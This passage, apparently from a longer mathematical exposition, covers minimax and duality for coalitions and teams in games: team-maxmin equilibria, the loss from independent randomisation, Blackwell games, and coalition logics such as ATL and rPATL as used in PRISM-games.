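The outer edge of $C$ runs from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ but curves towards the origin, passing through $(1/4, 1/4)$. $O$ contains every point with both coordinates above 1/4, including $(1/2,1/2)$, which is midway between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so no line can separate the two sets. Joint randomisation turns $C$ into a triangle. The proof then works, and the value is 1/2.

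The payoff is linear in each teammate's probability separately, but it is not even quasi-concave in the pair $(x,y)$. If the opponent flips a fair coin, the pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both yield 1/2, but their midpoint $(1/2,1/2)$ yields 1/4.

### Turn-based games are safe

In a turn-based game where everyone sees the whole past, a coalition loses nothing by randomising independently. Only one member moves at a time, and the others see the move before their own turns. By Kuhn's theorem, any strategy for the coalition, treated as a single player, is equivalent to one that draws each move separately at each history. The member whose turn it is can make that draw alone.

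Near-optimal play does not require randomisation. In a finite game tree, working backwards gives each member a best move at each history. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, note that a team therefore gets the same value whether or not its members can communicate. For infinite play with a bounded Borel payoff, the same conclusion follows from the proof of Martin's theorem. When only one side moves in a round, that round's matrix has a single row or a single column, so some pure move is optimal, or nearly optimal if the mover has infinitely many options.

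Having the players move in turn does not change the values if the moves are secret. In Farina's version of the three-bit game, the players turn over pennies one after another but keep them hidden until the end, and the values are still 1/4 and 1/2.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

When the members of a team must randomise independently, a strategy profile that gives the team the best payoff it can guarantee is called a team-maxmin profile. *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced this concept and proved that every finite game between a team and one adversary has such a profile, and that it forms a Nash equilibrium with some adversary strategy, meaning that no player gains by switching strategy alone.

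Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extended the theorem to infinite games with compact convex strategy sets, under concavity and semicontinuity conditions like those in Sion's theorem. The proof shows how much of the exchange survives. Let $\bar x$ be a team-maxmin profile for $n$ teammates, and let $u$ be the team's payoff. Iimura adds up what the members would get if each changed strategy alone:

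$$S(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i, \bar x_{-i}, y),$$

where $\bar x_{-i}$ means that everyone except member $i$ keeps to $\bar x$. Each term involves only one member's new strategy, so $S$ is concave in the whole profile $x$ even though $u$ is not, and Sion's theorem applies to $S$.

It remains to show that $\bar x$ is optimal for $S$. Suppose some $\hat x$ guaranteed more in $S$. Let every member move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from $\bar x$ to $\hat x$. The changes that involve one member at a time would raise the team's guarantee in the original game by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the changes that involve two or more members would lower it by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon^2$. For small $\varepsilon$ the guarantee would rise, which is impossible because $\bar x$ already gives the best guarantee in the original game. So $\bar x$ is optimal for $S$, and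 no member has a profitable change against the adversary's optimal strategy for $S$.

Iimura deduces a restricted minimax theorem, in which the maximum and minimum can be exchanged if the team may choose only among profiles that differ from $\bar x$ in at most one member's strategy. In the three-bit game, everyone tosses a fair coin in equilibrium and the team scores 1/4. If one teammate switches to 0 alone, the team still scores 1/4, but if both switch to 0 together, it scores 1/2. An equilibrium rules out only gains from switching alone, while the upper value also allows teammates to switch together. This is why a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium has a value, but a team game with an equilibrium may not.

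No equilibrium is better for the team than a team-maxmin equilibrium. In any equilibrium the adversary is minimising the team's payoff, so the team receives exactly what its profile guarantees, and $\bar x$ has the largest guarantee. Other equilibria can be much worse. Suppose the team scores 1 when both teammates pick 1 and 0 otherwise, whatever the adversary does. Both picking 0 is then an equilibrium worth 0, because neither teammate can improve the score alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* that the ratio between the team-maxmin payoff and the worst equilibrium payoff can be infinite even in games this small.

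### How much a team loses

Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each team has $k$ members with $m$ actions each. Schulman and Vazirani split the duality gap into two "defensive gaps", one for each team. A team's defensive gap is the amount by which its best guarantee worsens when its members must randomise independently instead of using a shared coin hidden from the other team.

To bound it, they turn a joint strategy into an independent one. They show that the obvious method, in which each member plays each action as often as the joint strategy does, can fail badly. For example, in a variant of the three-bit game, agreement on 0 is worth 1 point and agreement on 1 is worth 99. The best joint strategy plays 00 with probability 0.99 and 11 with probability 0.01, which guarantees 0.99.

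| Team's strategy | Probability of 00 | Probability of 11 | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint draw | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Each member picks 1 with probability 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| One member picks 1 with probability 0.01, the other tosses a fair coin | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| Each member picks 1 with probability 0.091 | 0.826 | 0.0083 | 0.826 |

If the members copy the frequencies, the rare pair occurs far too seldom, because both must choose it independently. The last row uses probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.99 and 0.01, and no independent strategy does better in this game. The exact probability is irrational, although the game has only three different payoffs. Basilico and colleagues note that this can happen with as few as two teammates.

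Schulman and Vazirani use $k$-th roots for a team of $k$. Let $P$ be the joint strategy and $p_n(i)$ the probability that it gives action $i$ to member $n$. They choose independent mixtures $\beta_n$ with

$$\beta_n(i) \ge m^{1/k - 1}\, p_n(i)^{1/k},$$

which is possible because the right-hand sides add up to at most 1. No joint action is likelier than any of its parts, so multiplying over the members gives

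$$\beta_1(i_1) \cdots \beta_k(i_k) \;\ge\; m^{1-k}\, P(i_1, \ldots, i_k).$$

Independent play therefore contains a copy of the joint strategy, scaled by $m^{1-k}$. If the game has value $v$ under joint randomisation, a Maximizer team loses at most $v(1 - m^{1-k})$ and a Minimizer team at most $(1-v)(1-m^{1-k})$. The duality gap is the sum of the two losses, so it is at most $1 - m^{1-k}$. The three-bit game has $v = 1/2$ and $m = k = 2$, and its loss of 1/4 attains the bound on a team's loss.

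With two actions per member, the largest possible gap is $1 - 2^{1-k}$, which is 1/2 for teams of two, 3/4 for teams of three and 511/512 for teams of ten. In the game that attains it, two teams play matching pennies, but a team's choice counts only if all its members choose the same bit. If only one team does this, it wins, and if neither does, they tie. When a team commits to independent draws, either "all 0" or "all 1" has probability at most $2^{-k}$. The other team makes the unanimous choice that loses only to the less likely of the two, and wins with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. The branching game with four copies in the previous section has values 1/4 and 3/4 under separate draws, so its gap of 1/2 is also the largest possible with two bits per side.

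For more than two actions, Schulman and Vazirani show that the largest gap is at least $1 - m^{-(1-o(1))k}$, where $o(1)$ tends to 0 as $k$ grows. They pick a fixed number of code words at random from the $m^k$ joint actions and decide in advance which code word beats which, so that for every small set of code words some other one beats them all. An independent team can give a noticeable probability to only a few code words, so the team that replies picks one that beats all of those.

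The order in which individual players commit can matter as much as the order of the teams. In the unanimity game, if two members of one team commit before any opponent does, the other team can secure at least 3/4, however large the teams are. Schulman and Vazirani also built a game with a gap of at least 1/9 for teams of $k \geq 2$ players, in which swapping the order of two opponents who commit consecutively changes the value by less than $7/(18k)$. For teams of a hundred, that change is under 0.004.

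### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues measure the loss by the price of uncorrelation, which is the team's guarantee with joint randomisation divided by its guarantee without it, for payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that with one adversary and $n - 1$ teammates, each with $m$ actions, the largest possible ratio is $m^{n-2}$.

A larger version of the three-bit game attains this. The team scores 1 if all its members pick the same action as the adversary. With a shared draw it matches with probability $1/m$, but with independent draws it can guarantee only $1/m^{n-1}$. Five teammates with ten actions each therefore lose a factor of 10,000. No game has a larger loss factor, because the team can always use the method in the third row of the table. One member plays each action as often as the best joint strategy assigns it to that member, and each of the others chooses uniformly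 among the actions the joint strategy assigns them with positive probability. Each joint action then has at least $1/m^{n-2}$ times its probability under the joint strategy.

Celli and Gatti studied the same question in game trees, where teammates may also learn different things during play. In one of their examples, the adversary picks an action, a spy on the team sees it, and the other teammates must match it without seeing it. With two matching teammates and two actions, the team can guarantee 1 if the spy can talk to the others during play, 1/2 if the team can only agree on a joint plan beforehand, and 1/4 if it can do neither. In larger games of this kind, with $L$ possible endings, the team's guarantee with communication during play can be $L/2$ times its guarantee with no communication.

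They also measured the loss in randomly generated games and found it extremely small, far below the worst case. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the bad examples reward the team only when its members agree exactly on something the adversary is trying to guess, and random payoffs will seldom have this form. The measurements suggest that the loss is small in typical games, but they provide little evidence about games built around coordination, such as a patrol whose guards must all arrive at the same gate.

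### A team as one forgetful player

The reduction to a two-player game assumes that the team randomises jointly and has common information. In the spy example, if the team can randomise over joint plans but cannot communicate, the game is a finite matrix game whose rows are the team's complete plans. The supremum and infimum can therefore be exchanged, and the game has a value. However, this value is 1/2, while a single fully informed player would get 1, so common information is also needed to obtain the value of the ordinary two-player game.

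Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Team Belief DAG*, describe this situation as a single player with imperfect recall, who sometimes forgets earlier moves or observations. In the three-bit game, the player picks a bit, forgets it, and picks again. Each stretch of unbroken memory corresponds to one teammate. Drawing a complete plan before the game is joint randomisation, while making a fresh draw at every decision is independent randomisation. Kuhn's theorem does not cover players with imperfect recall. Their fresh draws produce a set of strategies that is generally not convex, and exchanging maximum and minimum can change the result.

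Joint play can also be easier to compute. If the game is given as a table of payoffs, linear programming finds the best joint strategy, whereas Basilico and colleagues report that even a close approximation of the best independent guarantee is hard to compute. In game trees, finding the guarantee of one team against one player is NP-complete whether the team randomises jointly or independently. Zhang and colleagues proved that when both sides are teams, an algorithm with access to a solver for NP-complete problems can settle the joint case in polynomial time, while the independent case is complete for a class that also allows the algorithm to guess. Most researchers believe this class is larger.

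Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, cite a proof that finding just any equilibrium between a team and one adversary is complete for the class CLS, which also contains the problem of finding an approximate fixed point of gradient descent. Kalogiannis and colleagues showed that several standard learning methods, including gradient descent-ascent, fail to converge to the equilibrium in a team version of matching pennies.

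### Infinite play with public moves

In a Blackwell game with more than two players, a player's minmax value is the upper value when all the others form a coalition against that player and randomise independently:

$$\inf_{\sigma_{-i}} \sup_{\sigma_i} E_{\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}}(f_i).$$

The coalition is now the Minimizer. Suppose the lone player wins if the three bits are not all equal. In a single round, two opponents who randomise independently can hold this player's probability of winning to 3/4, but the player can guarantee only 1/2.

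Repeating the game does not remove the gap. If the payoff is the long-run share of rounds with unequal bits, the minmax value is still 3/4 and the lower value is still 1/2. The opponents can base their moves on past play, which the lone player also sees. Given the history, the opponents' next draws are independent, so the lone player has a reply that wins the round with probability at least 3/4.

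Repetition can widen the gap between the upper and lower values from 1/4 in one round to 1. Suppose the lone player wins if the long-run share of unequal rounds (its limit inferior) exceeds 0.6. If the lone player knows the strategies of independent opponents, that player can win each round with probability at least 3/4. By the law of large numbers, the long-run share is then almost surely above 0.6, so the upper value is 1. If the lone player commits first, the opponents can both pick that player's more likely bit in every round, which keeps the long-run share at or below 1/2, so the lower value is 0. If the opponents shared a fresh hidden coin in every round, the game would have value 0.

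Much of Martin's theory still holds when a game has no value. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that the minmax value is regular, meaning that its value for a Borel objective can be approximated using closed objectives contained in that objective and open objectives containing it. The result covers any finite number of players, each of whom may have countably many actions.

In their version of Martin's auxiliary game, the promises for each round must have a high enough minmax value for the lone player. Both halves of the proof then use the same order of commitment, so the proof doesn't need to exchange supremum and infimum in any round.

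In the example with the 0.6 threshold, we can replace the objective with the demand that from round 500 on, the share of unequal rounds never drops below 0.65. This objective is closed, because a play that violates it does so at some definite round. If the lone player wins each round with probability at least 3/4, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a violation by

$$\sum_{n=500}^{\infty} e^{-2n(0.1)^2} < 0.003.$$

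The closed objective therefore has minmax value above 0.997, although the game has no value.

Regularity can serve some of the purposes that determinacy serves in two-player games. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that if each of $n$ players has a Borel objective and finitely many actions, and their minmax values add up to more than $n-1$, then some play satisfies all the objectives. By regularity, they replace the objectives with closed subsets whose minmax values still add up to more than $n-1$. For each $m$, they consider the game that stops after $m$ rounds, in which a player wins if the history can still be continued into that player's closed set. This game is finite, so it has a Nash equilibrium, in which each player wins with probability at least the minmax value of their closed set. Since these probabilities add up to more than $n-1$, all the players win together with positive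 probability. By compactness, some infinite play then lies in all the closed sets.

The theorem fails with infinitely many actions. Suppose two players each name a whole number in every round, and each wants to name the larger one in all but finitely many rounds. A player who knows the other's strategy can succeed almost surely by naming large enough numbers. Both minmax values are therefore 1, but no play satisfies both players.

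The main use of the theorem is to prove that games with several players have approximate equilibria when payoffs do not depend on any finite beginning of the play. A shorter proof works for two players, in which each plays a strategy that is near-optimal in every subgame. *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* explains that this proof fails for three players because a near-optimal strategy secures only the lower value, and a player who could get the higher minmax value by replying to the others may want to deviate.

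### Hidden correlation from private observations

Members of a coalition can use their own moves to generate a shared coin toss. If two players each pick a bit and count equal bits as heads and different bits as tails, the result is fair as long as at least one of them picks by tossing a fair coin, whatever the other does. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues use such jointly controlled lotteries to let the players choose at random among several plays. When all moves are public, the result of the toss is public too, so it cannot help a coalition against an opponent who observes the moves.

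This changes if teammates see something that the opponent does not. Suppose the three-bit game is repeated with the team as Maximizer. Both teammates see all the bits, but the adversary sees only the second teammate's bits and never learns the score. In odd rounds, each teammate tosses a separate fair coin to choose a bit. Both teammates then know the first teammate's bit, which is hidden from the adversary, and they both play it in the following even round. They match the adversary with probability 1/4 in odd rounds and 1/2 in even rounds, for an average of 3/8. The team thus guarantees more than the 1/4 available to it in a single round, without being given a shared source of randomness.

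The secret bit lasts only one round, because the second teammate reveals it by playing it. The team then needs a new one, and creating it requires a round of weaker coordination. This is because the second teammate must predict the first one's move to match it for certain, and a move they can predict cannot carry a new secret.

If the adversary sees none of the team's bits, both teammates can repeat the first teammate's random opening bit forever, which gives them an expected score of 1/2 in every later round. But all those rounds depend on the same random bit. Against an adversary who always picks 0, the team scores in all of them or in none, so this plan is poor if the team needs its long-run average to exceed 0.3 with high probability. The alternating plan keeps using new random bits, and its long-run average is almost surely 3/8.

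A one-round delay has the same effect as permanent secrecy. Suppose the adversary sees every bit and every score one round later than the teammates do. The first teammate's coin from an odd round is then still secret in the next even round, so the alternating plan again guarantees 3/8.

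## What a coalition can enforce and what its opponents can prevent

Engineers who verify systems with several components write questions about coalitions in a formal language, so that a program can answer them. The standard one is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, define it for games with finitely many states, any number of players and no chance moves. Its basic formula is

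$$\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\,\psi,$$

which means that the players in $A$ have pure strategies, one each, that make the play satisfy the goal $\psi$ whatever the other players do. In ATL the goal is that something holds at the next step, or always, or until something else happens. The larger logic ATL* lets goals combine these, for example "either requests stop at some point or grants never stop".

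In one example, a train outside a gate may ask to enter, and a controller may grant, refuse or delay the request. A train with a grant may enter or give the grant up. The train and the controller together can get the train through the gate, but the train alone cannot, because the controller can refuse every request. If the controller must grant infinitely many requests whenever it receives infinitely many, the train alone can get in by asking again after every refusal. Forbidding the controller to leave a request pending forever is not enough, because it can still refuse each one.

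To check whether $A$ can reach a target set, a program starts with the target and repeatedly adds every state from which $A$ can force the next state into the set collected so far. With finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing.

### The duality rule

The train cannot secure entry, and the controller can secure that the train stays out. We can ask whether the second statement always follows from the first. Writing $\bar A$ for the players outside $A$, the rule would be

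$$\neg\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\,\psi \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle\!\langle \bar A \rangle\!\rangle\,\neg\psi.$$

The converse is always true, because if both sides had strategies that enforce their goals, playing them against each other would produce a play that both satisfies and violates $\psi$.

The rule is determinacy in logical notation. Let the payoff be 1 if the play satisfies $\psi$ and 0 otherwise, with $A$ as the Maximizer. With pure strategies and no chance moves, the lower value is 1 exactly when $A$ can enforce $\psi$, and the upper value is 0 exactly when the others can ensure that $\psi$ fails. The converse, that $A$ cannot enforce $\psi$ if the others can ensure that it fails, is the fact that the lower value never exceeds the upper one. The rule excludes a lower value of 0 with an upper value of 1, which is the only gap possible here.

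In turn-based games without chance, Borel determinacy implies that for every Borel goal, either the coalition can enforce the goal or its opponents can prevent it, even with infinitely many states and moves. This covers all the goals of ATL*, since they are Borel. The number of players makes no difference, because every member of a coalition sees the whole past and so the coalition can play as one player.

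With simultaneous moves and pure strategies, a coalition may be unable to enforce an outcome that its opponents are also unable to prevent. Matching pennies is an example. In the version given by Alur and colleagues, a process chooses the next value of a variable $x$ while its environment chooses the next value of $y$. The environment cannot force the values to be equal, and the process cannot force them to differ. In a second version, the environment has two more moves, "copy the new $x$" and "take the opposite of the new $x$", and can keep the values equal forever. Both versions have the same possible plays, so what a coalition can enforce depends on what each side knows when it chooses, as well as on which plays are possible.

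Even where the rule is valid, its right-hand side may be hard to write down. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby proved in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that standard ATL cannot express that a coalition can enforce the failure of "$p$ until $q$". The until condition fails if $q$ never happens, or if $p$ stops holding before $q$ happens. For a single play, one can treat the two cases separately. But a coalition may be able to guarantee that one of them occurs without being able to guarantee either one in particular, because its opponents decide which. Laroussinie and colleagues add an operator, "release", to express this ability.

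### Values and bounds

Once players randomise or chance moves, the formula needs a probability:

$$\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\,P_{\ge q}[\psi]$$

means that $A$ has a strategy under which $\psi$ has probability at least $q$ against every reply. This is a statement about one strategy and a bound. A statement about the coalition's value is different, and easier to dualise. If the game has a value, then the most that $A$ can guarantee for $\psi$ is 1 minus the most that the others can guarantee for its failure. By Martin's theorem this holds for every Borel goal in a finite game with simultaneous moves, if the members of each side randomise jointly.

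For bounds, the duality rule becomes

$$\neg\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle\,P_{\ge q}[\psi] \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle\!\langle \bar A \rangle\!\rangle\,P_{<q}[\psi],$$

and this is threshold determinacy. A value alone does not guarantee it.

| What is known about the game | Bounds $q$ at which the rule can fail |
|---|---|
| It has a value, and both sides have optimal strategies | None |
| It has a value, but one side has no optimal strategy | Only the value itself |
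| The lower and upper values differ | Every bound strictly between them, and possibly the two end points |

The explosive snowball belongs in the middle row, and the rule fails for it at 1/2. If the teammates randomise independently, the three-bit game belongs in the last row, and the rule fails for it at every bound strictly between 1/4 and 1/2.

### How PRISM-games defines a coalition formula

The program PRISM-games checks such formulas automatically. Chen, Forejt and colleagues describe the logic behind it, rPATL, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. A typical question is whether nodes 1 and 2 of a network can ensure that a protocol finishes within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever nodes 3 and 4 do. Chen and colleagues used the tool on an algorithm for sharing electricity among households and found that users could have a strong incentive to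 deviate from it.

Their games are turn-based, with chance moves and finitely many states. To evaluate a formula for the coalition $C$, they merge its members into one player and everyone else into another. The formula with a bound is true if there is a strategy for the first player that meets the bound against every strategy of the second. There are also numerical queries, which return

$$\sup_{\sigma}\inf_{\pi} P_{\sigma,\pi}(\psi) \quad\text{or}\quad \inf_{\sigma}\sup_{\pi} P_{\sigma,\pi}(\psi),$$

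where $\sigma$ is the coalition's strategy and $\pi$ that of its opponents. The first query is for a coalition that wants $\psi$ to be likely, and the second for one that wants it to be unlikely. Asking the first query about $C$ and the second about its opponents gives the same number whenever the game has a value, so Martin's theorem is all this needs.

Chen and colleagues also state the duality rule for bounds as an equivalence and derive it from Martin's theorem. The equivalence is correct for their logic, but Martin's theorem alone does not prove it. The proof also requires that both sides have optimal strategies. A finite automaton can track any goal that the logic can express, and adding the automaton's state to the game gives a finite turn-based game in which the winner depends only on what happens infinitely often. Both sides have optimal strategies in such games, so the rule holds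 at every bound.

For more complicated goals the rule can fail even on a finite turn-based game. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the coalition or its opponents move next. The chosen side waits for some number of rounds, at least one, and stops, after which chance tosses a coin forever. If the coalition waited $i$ rounds, it succeeds unless the first $i$ tosses are all tails. If the opponents waited $j$ rounds, the coalition succeeds only if the first $j$ tosses are all tails. Either side fails if it waits forever. This is the earlier game with value 1/2 and no winner at 1/2, now with only a few states. Its goal is Borel, but checking it requires comparing the number of rounds waited with the number of tails at the start of the tosses. Neither number has an upper limit, so no finite automaton can make the comparison.

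Formulas in rPATL can also bound the expected cost or reward collected before reaching a target. The user chooses whether the reward of a play that never reaches the target counts as zero, as infinite or as the total collected over the whole play. That total may be unbounded, so under the last convention the exchange of supremum and infimum follows from the least-fixed-point argument for total rewards instead of from Martin's theorem.

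*Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended these methods to simultaneous moves. Numerical queries are still safe because finite games of this kind have values, but the rule for bounds can fail, as the explosive snowball shows. Merging a coalition into one player can also now change what it can enforce, because it lets the members randomise jointly.

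*Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games* (Naumov and Ros, 2019) studies one-round games in which some outcomes are failures, and its logic attaches the probability to avoiding failure. The formula means that a coalition can avoid failure with probability at least $p$ and is certain to achieve its goal if it does. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is overtaking another when a truck approaches. If the first car accelerates, its probability of passing safely is 0.9 when the second car brakes, 0.6 when the second car keeps its speed and 0 when the second car also accelerates. The two cars together can secure a safe pass with probability 0.9, but the first car alone cannot secure any positive probability.

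One of Naumov and Ros's axioms says that if one coalition can ensure "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$" with safety level $p$, and a separate coalition can ensure $\varphi$ with level $q$, then together they can ensure $\psi$ with the *larger* of $p$ and $q$. This is because each coalition's level holds whatever everyone else does, so the combined strategy inherits both. Naumov and Ros proved that their axioms yield every formula that is true in all their games. The duality rule does not follow from the axioms, because players choose pure actions simultaneously and the games include matching pennies, where the rule fails.

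In a logic by Nils Bulling and Wojciech Jamroga, the formula includes an assumption about how the opponents behave. If that assumption fixes the opponents' probabilities, only the coalition optimises, so there is no supremum and infimum to exchange.

### Incomplete information and agreement

Suppose a key is in one of two boxes. A player who does not know which box holds it may open one, and nobody else has a move. The player cannot guarantee finding the key, and the other players cannot guarantee that the search fails. The duality rule therefore fails even though nobody opposes the player. If the key is equally likely to be in either box, the player finds it with probability 1/2 whichever box they open, so the game has a value.

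Incomplete information also makes formulas much harder to check. Alur and colleagues showed that no algorithm can check ATL formulas in general in this setting. *Probabilistic ATL with Incomplete Information* proves that with probabilities added, the problem is decidable for memoryless strategies and undecidable for strategies with memory. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) therefore restricts agents to memoryless strategies. This can break duality, because a game can lose its value when players are restricted to memoryless strategies, even if they all see everything, as in the Bad Match.

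A subtler difficulty is that many of these logics restrict only the strategies of the coalition named in the formula, while its opponents may reply with any strategy. Applying the duality rule swaps the two roles and moves the restriction to the former opponents, so the two sides of the rule refer to different sets of strategies.

Ballot, Malvone and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Stochastic Abilities*, provide an example of this. In their games chance gives each player a private set of usable actions, and the players do not randomise. An arm wrestler, for instance, is right-handed with probability 0.8, and the opponent is a right-handed player who never gives up with probability 0.75 and a left-handed one with probability 0.15. The remaining opponents are cowards. The wrestler can try intimidation, and if that fails compete with the stronger hand. This wins unless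 the opponent is not a coward and has the same strong hand, so the probability of winning is at least

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.75 - 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.37.$$

In the definition of the coalition formula, a member's strategy may depend only on that member's own set of actions (or, in another version, on the sets of the whole coalition), while the opponents' strategies may depend on everyone's sets. Suppose chance allows player 1 only heads or only tails, with probability 1/2 each, and player 1 wins if player 2 shows the same side. In the formula about player 1, player 2 may know which side it will be and always avoid it, so player 1 can secure only a winning probability of 0. In the formula about player 2, player 2 must choose without knowing the side, so player 1 wins with probability 1/2. Player 1 therefore cannot secure a winning probability of 0.3, but player 2 cannot hold it below 0.3 either.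 No minimax theorem could close this gap, because the two numbers come from different pairs of strategy sets.

Coalitions also have to agree on a strategy. Suppose two players win if they open the same box. "Both left" and "both right" are winning plans, so the ATL formula for "the pair can win" is true. But if each player knows only that a winning plan exists, they may open different boxes. *Explicit Strategies and Quantification for ATL with Incomplete Information and Probabilistic Games* introduces a logic that refers to strategies explicitly, to describe those that players with incomplete information can identify and follow. Whether a formula requires such strategies is a matter of definition, and a stricter requirement makes "the coalition cannot secure the goal" true in more cases without giving the opponents any new power.

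### A logic with long-run averages

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) adds long-run average payoffs to ATL*. The new formula holds when a coalition has a single strategy that enforces a temporal goal and also keeps certain averages at or above given bounds. Having a separate strategy for each is not enough. For example, a lone player who must choose between staying forever in a safe state with payoff 0 and staying forever in an unsafe state with payoff 1 can enforce either safety or an average of 1, but not both.

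In a larger example, two robots carry pallets from two loading bays, each serving its own production line. They can move a pallet only if they choose the same bay, and other traffic may block the aisle, though not twice in a row. A delivery adds 4 to its line's total, and a blocked attempt subtracts 1 from both lines' totals. Suppose the traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can. If the robots alternate between the bays, a full cycle takes six steps and gives each line $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$, an average of 1/3 per step. They cannot guarantee both lines a higher average, because against this traffic every delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 2 to the lines' combined total. The robots need to remember which bay they served last, so no memoryless strategy serves both lines forever.

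The players in these games choose pure actions simultaneously. Najib reduces the formula to a turn-based game between two players, in which the coalition first picks an action for each member and the opponents reply after seeing these actions. Seeing them gives the opponents no advantage, because the formula already allows them to know the coalition's strategy, and with pure strategies, deterministic moves and a visible past they can compute its next action. The extra turn doubles the number of steps in each round. Long-run averages stay the same because every payoff counts twice, but "at the next step" would now refer to the middle of a round, so Najib tracks the temporal goal with an automaton that advances once per round. The coalition can satisfy the formula exactly when the first player wins the resulting game.

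This turn-based game always has a winner because its goal is Borel, but this does not make the duality rule hold for the original game. If the coalition loses, its opponents have a winning strategy that may use the coalition's current action, which they do not see in the original game. In matching pennies, for example, the Maximizer shows a coin first in the reduced game and loses, while in the original game neither side can enforce its goal. Najib also notes that the reduction does not extend directly to randomised strategies. The reason is again that opponents do not see the coalition's current action, and they cannot compute it even if they know the probabilities.

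Checking a formula with a bound on one average is as hard as checking an ATL* formula, and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The same is true with bounds on several averages if coalitions have finite memory, but the complexity is unknown if their memory is unlimited. A coalition with finite memory can enforce any bound strictly below the best one it could enforce with unlimited memory, but not always the best bound itself.

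### Which numbers are values

Checking a formula with a bound requires comparing the bound with the game's value. In a finite turn-based reachability game with rational probabilities, the value is rational because both sides have optimal strategies that use no memory or randomness. Fixing these strategies leaves a finite Markov chain, whose reachability probabilities solve linear equations with rational coefficients.

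Simultaneous moves change this. Suppose each side shows heads or tails, and the Maximizer wins if the coins match. If the Maximizer shows heads and the Minimizer tails, the Minimizer wins. If it is the other way round, the Minimizer wins with probability 1/2, and otherwise they play again. If the value is $v$, the round has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ v/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose value is $1/(2 - v/2)$. Setting this equal to $v$ gives $v^2 - 4v + 2 = 0$, so $v = 2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.586$. Every number in the rules is rational, and the value is not.

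In *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) proved that the values of absorbing games with rational data and $m$ actions for each side are exactly the real algebraic numbers of degree at most $m$. An absorbing game, like this one, has a single state in which the sides still have choices to make, and the payoff is fixed once play leaves that state. A real number is algebraic of degree $m$ if $m$ is the lowest degree of a polynomial with rational coefficients that has it as a root. For example, the cube root of 3 has degree 3, so it is the value of a game with three actions for each side but of no such game with two. Miquel Oliu-Barton had shown in 2021 that the degree cannot exceed $m$, and in 2023 he and Guillaume Vigeral conjectured that every real algebraic number of degree at most $m$ occurs.

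The proof uses games in which every pair of actions ends the play with positive probability. If actions $i$ and $j$ end it with probability $q_{ij}$ and payoff $w_{ij}$, the value is the only number $z$ for which the matrix with entries

$$q_{ij}\,(w_{ij} - z)$$

has value 0. Each entry is the expected gain or loss, compared with $z$, from the play ending in this round. For a given algebraic number $\alpha$, Asadi and Chatterjee construct rational data for which some mixture of the rows makes every column of this matrix average exactly 0 at $z = \alpha$, and some mixture of the columns does the same for every row. Each side can then hold the matrix game to 0, so $\alpha$ is the value.

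The same matrix can be used to test whether the game's value is at least a given number $q$. The matrix's value falls strictly as $z$ rises, so the game's value is at least $q$ exactly when the matrix's value at $z = q$ is at least 0. If $q$ is rational, all the entries are rational, and linear programming can check this without computing the game's irrational value. In the coin game the matrix has value $1/492$ at $z = 7/12$ and $-1/85$ at $z = 3/5$, so the game's value lies between $7/12$ and $3/5$. When a game has several undecided states, the unknown value of each enters the matrices of the others, and one such test is not enough.

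The duality rule still holds when the value is irrational. The bounds in rPATL formulas are rational, so they never equal an irrational value, and one side always wins with some margin. Irrational values do make computation harder. A program cannot print such a value as a fraction, and if it only narrows down an interval around the value, it may need very high precision to exclude a nearby bound. If the value is rational and equals the bound, the interval never excludes the bound.

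In that case, even knowing the exact value may not be enough to tell whether the formula holds. One-round matching pennies and the explosive snowball both have value 1/2, but the Maximizer can guarantee a probability of at least 1/2 only in matching pennies.
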